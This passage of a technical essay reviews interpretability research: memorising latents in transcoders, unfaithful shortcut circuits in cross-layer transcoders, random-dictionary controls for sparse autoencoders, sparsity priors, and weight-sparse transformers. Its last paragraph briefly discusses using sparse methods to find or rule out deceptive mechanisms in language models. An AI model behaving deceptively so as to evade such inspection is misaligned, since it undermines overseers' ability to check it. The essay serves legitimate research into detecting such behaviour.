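where w and b are learned numbers. This latent recognises p and outputs p, which is the right answer because p has no negative entries. The general latents for the first three dimensions shifted so that they were inactive on p.

If decoder directions have length 1, the two ways of handling p cost:

| Latents active on p | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three general latents | 3 | 3 |
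| One memorising latent | 1 | 1.73 |

The 1.73 is the length of p, √3. Absorption saves activation in a similar way, by putting two directions into one latent.

Memorising latents like this one need both a repeated input and a penalty on activity. Olah found that the product of the input's frequency and the penalty's size determines whether the latent appears, and the table shows why. With a penalty of λ per active latent, memorising reduces the total penalty by 2λ each time p occurs, so the average reduction is 2λ times p's share of the data. No single text makes up 5% of a real training set, but a latent that replaced 50 others, instead of three, would reduce the average penalty by about as much on an input that made up only 0.2%.

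The invented latent can mislead even close to p. Suppose it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and the general latents stay inactive nearby. Given the input (0.7, 1, 1, 0, …), the real layer returns it unchanged, but the transcoder returns 0.7 in all three dimensions. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the layer combines the three dimensions. Language models do memorise some passages, and a memorising latent would be correct for those. Reconstruction error on p is zero whether or not the real layer memorises p, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

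### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, raising x₁ by 0.1 raises only the first output of the real layer, but it raises all three outputs of the memorising latent. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the real layer's table (J_MLP) and the transcoder's (J_TC). Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive in a large model. Olah instead multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant.

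In the example above, six of the nine slopes for the first three dimensions are 1 when they should be 0, so the penalty is 6. Changing the latent's slope can reduce the penalty only to 2, because one latent can move the output along only one direction, while the real layer moves it along three. In Olah's experiment, Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent, but the general latents for p's dimensions remained slightly off.

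A transcoder can satisfy the penalty without learning the right mechanism. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can supply a steep slope while being barely active. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 0.99) has the correct slope at p but an activation of only 0.01, so it adds almost nothing to the L1 penalty, whereas L0 would count it the same as any other active latent. Olah reduced the problem by passing activations through tanh, which levels off, so that the L1 penalty behaves more like L0.

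A perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, its Jacobian should contain one large effect for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. Olah regards the small effects as byproducts of superposition that a transcoder should not copy.

Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to treat it like early results a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The note shows that a sparsity penalty can create a false mechanism, but does not estimate how often this happens in language models.

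### Latents that write to later layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, every transcoder has to predict the model's real state after a single step, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) weakens this safeguard, because each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

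The design makes sense because models often strengthen the same signal in layer after layer, and a CLT can represent the whole chain with one latent. In one comparison, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. But on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer version showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the CLT version did not. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the model does use this reinforcement, the CLT is unfaithful.

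Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the sparsity penalty rewards such omissions. They built a two-layer network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from inputs of 1 or −1. Its first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1),

and its second layer outputs ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when both XORs are true. The CLT reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Eight first-layer latents formed a lookup table of input combinations and wrote the second layer's answer directly. Per-layer transcoders found the real second step.

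The arithmetic is the same as for p. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e, g and the final output are all 1. Three latents that match these neurons cost 3. One latent that recognises the combination and writes all three values costs 1 in L0 and 1.73 in L1, since a CLT's penalty uses the length of all the latent's decoder directions joined into one vector. (Lange and colleagues rescaled the activations before training, so their exact costs differ.)

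### Replies and proposed fixes

One reader asked whether the difference matters if a single step can do the whole task. Another cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and wanted to see the CLT fail on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange replied that faithfulness is the stronger requirement, since two multiplication methods can agree on every input and still be different circuits.

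The Boolean network supports Lange's reply. The one-step formula

ReLU(|a − b| + |c − d| − 3)

gives exactly the network's final output for all inputs between −1 and 1, and four first-layer latents are enough to compute it. Testing more inputs in that range would never expose it. An intervention does: cutting the connection between the two layers breaks the real network, but the one-step formula has no such connection to cut.

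Lange and colleagues' preferred fix is to measure the length of a latent's decoder direction in each layer separately, then add the lengths up. A latent that writes with length 1 to each of four layers would then have a total of 4, instead of the √4 = 2 given by the length of the joined decoder vector. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how activity was spread over the layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. The tanh function in the usual CLT penalty may explain why the spread changed so little. With a scale of 1, tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(4) is just under 1, so doubling the length raises the penalty by less than 4%. The open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) still uses the length of the joined vector.

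Another proposal is to let latents write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a five-layer limit would also cut the number of decoders from 3,240 to at most 400. Shortcuts within those five layers would still be possible. Lange and colleagues had not tested the idea.

### Evidence from real language models

In GPT-2 small, Lange and colleagues' CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had about the same number in every layer. This fits their argument, but it also fits a CLT working as intended, with one early latent replacing a chain of later ones.

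In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a less lopsided pattern in Qwen3-8B when they let a CLT divide a budget of 360 active latents among 36 layers. The middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, received the most, peaking at 14.4. The third layer still received 13.8, far more than its difficulty would suggest, and the last received 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues consider the early layers' share consistent with Lange's argument. Their budget may add to the incentive, because it ranks latents by activation times joined decoder length, so a latent can improve its rank by writing to more layers without using more of the budget.

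Dividing the budget this way also raised the CLT's replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. This score is the share of influence on the answer that passes only through latents, not through error terms. Shortcuts and faithful latents can both raise the score, so it can't be used to detect invented mechanisms.

The explanations conflict most clearly on the MIT software licence, which appears many times in training data. Gemma 2 2B completes a list of verbs in the licence with "sell". Per-layer transcoders included latents for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering these changed the completion from "sell" to "selling". The same latents were active on a made-up licence and on 11 of 20 other verb lists, but on none of 20 control texts. The CLT had no matching latents, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation. The steering result favours the per-layer explanation, though Lange and colleagues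 accept that the model may use a lookup table here and that the per-layer transcoders may have invented the extra step.

Broader tests do not show that CLTs are consistently worse. Ameisen and colleagues changed latents in an 18-layer model and compared the effects with those in its CLT replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the similarity fell with each further layer. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar scores.

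Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, applied the Jacobian test to per-layer transcoders. They found that some latents nearly copy single neurons, with similar encoder and decoder directions. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the real layer had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The neuron copies alone reached the same score, while all other latents together reached only about 0.05. A sparse replacement cannot score close to 1 if the real layer moves its output in many directions, but in late layers, keeping only the layer's most active neurons scored as well as the transcoder or better.

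The neuron copies include latents for the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, so transcoders do recover some real mechanisms. It is less clear whether the other latents correspond to real mechanisms. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for latents that detect 1,500 two-word phrases, the best latent's strongest example contained the phrase in about three-quarters of cases, compared with almost none for single neurons. They are unsure whether these are memorising latents, since frequent phrases are repeated inputs, or whether the model represents each phrase with several neurons. They also tested only slopes, not the effects of larger interventions.

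In a preliminary check of two CLTs, they found that latents that write more to later layers tend to resemble individual neurons less. This is weak evidence of shortcuts, because a latent that correctly combines the work of several layers would also differ from any one neuron.

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to sparsity itself. A transcoder's Jacobian can cover at most as many independent directions as there are active latents. They replaced latents with small linear maps, each of which can cover many directions, and got a substantially better match in an 18-layer model with the same number of active parts. The transcoders' match also seemed to worsen as the transcoders got larger. For example, they describe transcoder latents for single facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5", where the model may instead rotate numbers on circles.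 These results are also preliminary.

Transcoders still do better than SAEs in at least one test with a known answer. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), the transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the network's true output directions, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's. Predicting a layer's output from its input seems to constrain the latents usefully, even though it doesn't guarantee the right mechanism.

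In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the model's weights into simple parts that add up to the originals, instead of building a replacement with its own computation. They then look for the few parts needed on each input. The remaining parts must be removable in any combination. For example, if two parts cancel, removing only one changes the output even though removing both does not, so both count as needed.

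In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, this method needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but the advantage disappeared when the training objectives matched. It only partly met its requirement. When the researchers searched for the most damaging combination of supposedly unneeded parts, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160.

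## Tests of whether sparsity lies in the model or in the method

A short explanation is weak evidence that a network is sparse if the method can return only short explanations. Methods that can also return dense explanations provide better evidence, as do comparisons that change either the model or the method's assumptions while keeping everything else fixed.

### Letting the data choose

Economists have a similar problem when a dataset has almost as many possible predictors as observations. Many build in sparsity by using the lasso or a related method. *Economic Predictions with Big Data* (Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri, 2021) instead estimates the degree of sparsity. Its prior sets each predictor's coefficient to exactly zero with probability 1 − q, and otherwise draws it from a normal distribution with variance σ²γ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. So q is the share of predictors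 that matter, and γ is the typical size of their effects relative to the noise.

They made every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely in advance, and did the same for

R² = qkγ² / (qkγ² + 1),

which is roughly the share of the variation that the k possible predictors explain. With k = 100 and R² = 0.5, the product qkγ² is 1. Five predictors with typical effects of 0.45 satisfy this, and so do a hundred with typical effects of 0.1. The prior gives both cases equal weight and leaves the data to decide between them.

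| What the researchers predicted | Possible predictors | Observations | Share of predictors the data favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 23% |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 | All |
| US stock market returns above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | All, but only marginally |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | About 1.4 million | An intermediate share |
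| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Close to zero |
| US court rulings on government takings of property | 138 | 312 | All |

Only the murder rates clearly supported a sparse model. For industrial production, the best models had about 30 predictors, but the data did not determine which 30. Giannone and colleagues suggest that many predictors carry similar information. This kind of redundancy is also why circuit searches can return different edges from run to run.

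The study also shows how a sparsity prior can create a clear pattern of selected predictors. When the analysis included only models with a low q, some predictors were selected and others excluded more consistently, even in datasets that favoured dense models. In simulated data where all 100 predictors mattered, the lasso set far too many coefficients to zero. The study's own method usually came close to the true share of relevant predictors, though it also favoured sparsity when the predictors explained very little. On real data, small models generally predicted less accurately than larger ones, except for murder rates.

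A prior that allows dense answers can also introduce bias. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*, a reply to an earlier draft, Fava and Lopes (2020) added two columns of random numbers to five of the datasets. For murder rates, the model included each column less than 4% of the time. For stock market returns, it included one of them 71% of the time. The stock market dataset has only 68 observations, which provide too little data to tell us much about any predictor, and the prior gives each predictor a 50% chance of inclusion.

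Fava and Lopes argue that the model overcounts predictors because including one with a tiny coefficient is almost the same as leaving it out. When they replaced the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails, the number of predictors included more than half the time fell from 106 to 30 for court rulings, and only 7 of 130 passed that mark for industrial production. They still agree that economists should not assume sparsity without evidence. *Forecasting macroeconomic data with Bayesian VARs* (2022) also found that the apparent sparsity of its results depended heavily on the prior. Testing for sparsity therefore requires checking whether the result holds under several priors.

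Most circuit searches either keep an edge at full strength or remove it, so they cannot return an explanation in which every edge counts a little. Giannone and colleagues point out that a regression method that can select predictors but not shrink their effects produces sparse models almost by construction. Deng and colleagues add a dense channel that exempts part of an activation from an SAE's sparsity prior, but they set the channel's size in advance instead of inferring it from the data.

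A simple substitute is to report faithfulness at every circuit size instead of at one chosen size. If a hundred components contribute equally, each one added recovers another 1% of the signal, whereas a single component responsible for the whole effect recovers all of it at once. Researchers can run a network on as many inputs as they like, so they can measure this curve more precisely than economists can measure theirs. The curve would not reveal redundant copies. Finding those requires ablating components together or searching again with the first circuit removed.

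Giannone and colleagues argue that a problem is sparse or dense only relative to predictors chosen in advance, because afterwards one can always rotate the axes until a single new predictor captures the whole relationship. This matters for SAEs, whose axes are learned to fit the activations. Sparsity along axes fixed beforehand would be stronger evidence that the model itself is sparse, although sparsity along an SAE's axes is not automatic, because one dictionary has to represent all the activations.

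Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and they trace circuits through the neurons without a learned dictionary. This is good evidence that learned dictionaries are not the only source of the sparsity researchers find. It doesn't show how much of the sparsity comes from the circuit search, which still selects the neurons to keep.

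### Random dictionaries

If an SAE with random latents does as well on a test as a trained one, passing the test does not show that the trained SAE found the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* makes this comparison on Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 73,728 latents, using three kinds of partly random SAE:

- With a frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and fixed, but the encoder learns when the latent should be active.
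- With a frozen encoder, random directions determine which inputs excite each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
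| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | About 0.6 | 0.63 |

The causal-editing test swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language people speak in Paris.

The researchers also measured how easy the latents were to interpret. One language model described each latent from the passages that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. These predictions were 90% accurate for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

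The soft-frozen SAE's high scores are weak evidence that random directions are enough, because both its directions and its encoder can still learn. A direction can have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and 0.6 with a feature orthogonal to that point. The fully frozen SAEs did clearly worse at reconstruction and causal editing, so learning does improve scores on those two tests.

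Classification with a single latent was a poorer test. With 225 active latents, the trained SAE and the one with the frozen decoder both scored 0.70, and the one with the frozen encoder scored 0.65. The researchers suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will match some of them by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

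A control can also randomise the model instead of the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues did this with OthelloGPT, and SAEs trained on an untrained copy almost completely failed to reconstruct the board. Chance patterns can pass a readability test more easily because it lacks the correct answer that the board test has for every square.

### Changing the architecture

*Sanity Checks* also tests SAEs on synthetic data with known features, where the number of features recovered depended heavily on the type of SAE. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and every SAE was given the correct dictionary size and sparsity budget. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the three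 other types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common features.

The number of active features varied from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so BatchTopK's budget, which limits only the average, was closer to the truth than TopK's. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. A strong sparsity prior can therefore help an SAE find the true features even when the prior is slightly wrong.

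An SAE's sparsity setting can affect which features it recovers as much as its architecture does. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained SAEs on a toy model that represented 22 features well. With about four active latents, a TopK SAE recovered all 22, while an L1 SAE recovered 77% of them on average. With 13 active latents, the TopK SAE recovered only 11%, although its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower than with four. Choosing between the two TopK SAEs by reconstruction error would therefore have favored the one that recovered fewer features.

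Each architecture also has a built-in assumption about the shape of concepts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts correspond to clusters of activations at −1, 0 and 1 on a line. Any ReLU latent that is active on the middle cluster will also be active on at least one of the outer ones, so no single latent can isolate the middle concept. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most strongly activated latents, which suits concepts that lie in different directions from the origin.

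Their alternative, SpaDE, gives each latent a location and scores it by −λ times its squared distance from the input. A function called sparsemax then subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the activations add up to 1. With λ = 1 and latents located at −1, 0 and 1, an input at 0 activates only the middle latent. An input at 0.2 gives the middle latent an activation of 0.8 and the right-hand one 0.2. The number of active latents can vary between inputs. An L1 penalty would have no effect because the activations always add up to 1.

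On synthetic clusters, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did badly on a concept that no flat boundary could separate from the others, and TopK SAEs did badly on concepts with more dimensions than their budget of active latents. SpaDE handled both, and it also separated concepts better in an image model and in a small language model trained on formal languages. Its latents picked out the neck, paws, eyes, ears and snout in photographs of English springer spaniels. SpaDE had some advantage in the synthetic tests, because Hindupur and colleagues designed it for the two properties they built into the data.

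They attribute most of SpaDE's success to its ability to tile manifolds. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same behaviour as a drawback when ten latents divided Haiku's curve of character counts. Whether a new architecture improves an explanation therefore depends on whether the researcher wants a detector for each region or a description of the whole shape.

Hindupur and colleagues conclude that there may be no best SAE and that researchers should fit the design to what they know about the data's geometry. Nobody knows that geometry in advance for most of what a language model represents, but researchers can train several types of SAE and see which latents recur. Agreement between architectures is better evidence than agreement between runs of the same architecture with different random seeds, because two runs with the same prior can share the same mistake.

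### Building sparsity into the model

Another approach keeps the search method fixed and changes the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code, setting most weights to zero after each training step and keeping only the largest in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

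The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while reaching a set level of performance, and fixed the other nodes at their average activations. The nodes were individual neurons, individual channels of an attention head, and individual reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge was any non-zero weight between two nodes.

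Circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with similar pretraining loss. Both sets of circuits came from the same pruning method, so the method alone does not determine their size. But some of the gap may come from how the researchers count edges. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them and a weight-sparse model may have only a few, even though both circuits contain 20 nodes.

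The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers its type. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so they may also contribute to other computations.

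A circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a longer list would dilute this signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the circuit describes what the model does.

To get such a small circuit for lists, the researchers removed a few redundant nodes by hand and scaled up others to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition, though they think the redundancy was harmless here. Training for sparse weights had therefore not removed all the redundancy, and the published circuit has less of it than the model does.

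#### The cost in capability

When a model's total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes its circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not found a way to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A post by a member of the team, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls this inefficiency a "terrible cost" of getting clean circuits.

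The small circuits therefore show what a model can do under this constraint, but not whether ordinary models work the same way. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between them. They call the results preliminary.

#### Separate circuits in sparse models

Wu and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' models to test whether sparse weights would make a model use one circuit for differently worded versions of a task. They looked at choosing between quotation marks and choosing between "else" and "elif" in Python. The sparse models still used different circuits for different templates.

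Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose, to about the level that Wu and colleagues found between templates of the quotation-mark task. They suggest that sparser models may reuse the same neurons for different functions instead of merging separate algorithms into one, but they leave the question open. Chance could also contribute to the overlap, since two random circuits of 100 edges share one edge on average in a model with 10,000 edges, but ten in a model with 1,000.

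#### Masks that learn the task

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a 2026 LessWrong post, replicated Gao and colleagues' main results but found evidence that the pruned circuits differ from the model's real computation. It reports that pruning reached a low loss even on a nonsense task. It also reports that the pruned model can lack important attention patterns, that nodes can play different roles in it than in the full model, and that the circuit may generalise differently.

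The nonsense task is a random control for circuit masks. Learning a mask is a kind of training, because it can search a huge number of subsets for one that happens to give the right answers. Low loss and a small circuit are therefore not enough to show that the model uses that circuit to perform the task. The list circuit has better support, since it predicted an error that the unpruned model later made.

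### The case for keeping the prior

The simplest defence of sparsity is that people have to read the explanation. Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time on each circuit they interpreted, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. At the same rate, a circuit 16 times larger would take at least three working weeks, and probably longer because the parts interact. The time required justifies showing people a short explanation, but it is no reason to believe the network is equally simple.

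According to superposition theory, a sparse explanation could describe a dense network's computation better than the network's own weights do, because the dense network approximates a much larger sparse one. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes "interference weights", which do nothing useful for the model and connect features only because those features share the residual stream. Removing these weights could recover the sparse model. But this argument holds only if the theory is true of the network, and a method that assumes sparsity cannot confirm that.

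Statisticians have another defence, called the "bet on sparsity". When a problem has many unknowns, limited data and no further structure, no method can recover a dense answer, so researchers might as well use a method that works when the answer is sparse.

Giannone and colleagues accept that a method has to assume some structure, but sparsity is only one option. A method can also assume that many predictors reflect a few common factors, or that there are many small effects. Ridge regression makes the second assumption, and it did best in Tibshirani's simulation with eight equal effects. Similarly, the modular-addition network's computation is spread over hundreds of neurons, but a sum of a few cosines describes it well. The choice of assumption also matters less when researchers can collect as much data from a network as they want.

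#### The strong feature hypothesis

SAEs can be useful if a model represents many of the things it tracks as directions in its activations, and there is plenty of evidence that models do. The strong feature hypothesis is the further claim that a model represents everything it computes with in this way, and that people can understand each direction on its own. If that were true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the model. Finding more readable latents does not establish the hypothesis, because it gives no information about the computation that the latents leave out.

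Critics of the hypothesis argue that some directions may hold intermediate values, like the counter in a program's loop. These values don't correspond to anything in the text, and only someone who already understands the procedure could interpret them. Researchers who judge latents by the passages that activate them would probably dismiss a latent that tracks such a value as unreadable.

A system can also behave as if it knows something that it does not represent explicitly. A chess program may choose a move by comparing thousands of continuations. It stores the chosen move, but no single internal value contains the reason for it. If a language model makes some of its decisions in a similar way, a larger dictionary will not contain the reasons for them either.

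How much this criticism matters depends on what people use a sparse explanation for. A sparse method may be a good way to find an example of deceptive behaviour, since that requires only one mechanism that passes further tests. But researchers who want to rule out deception by checking every latent have to assume that any deceptive mechanism would appear as a readable latent, as the strong feature hypothesis claims.
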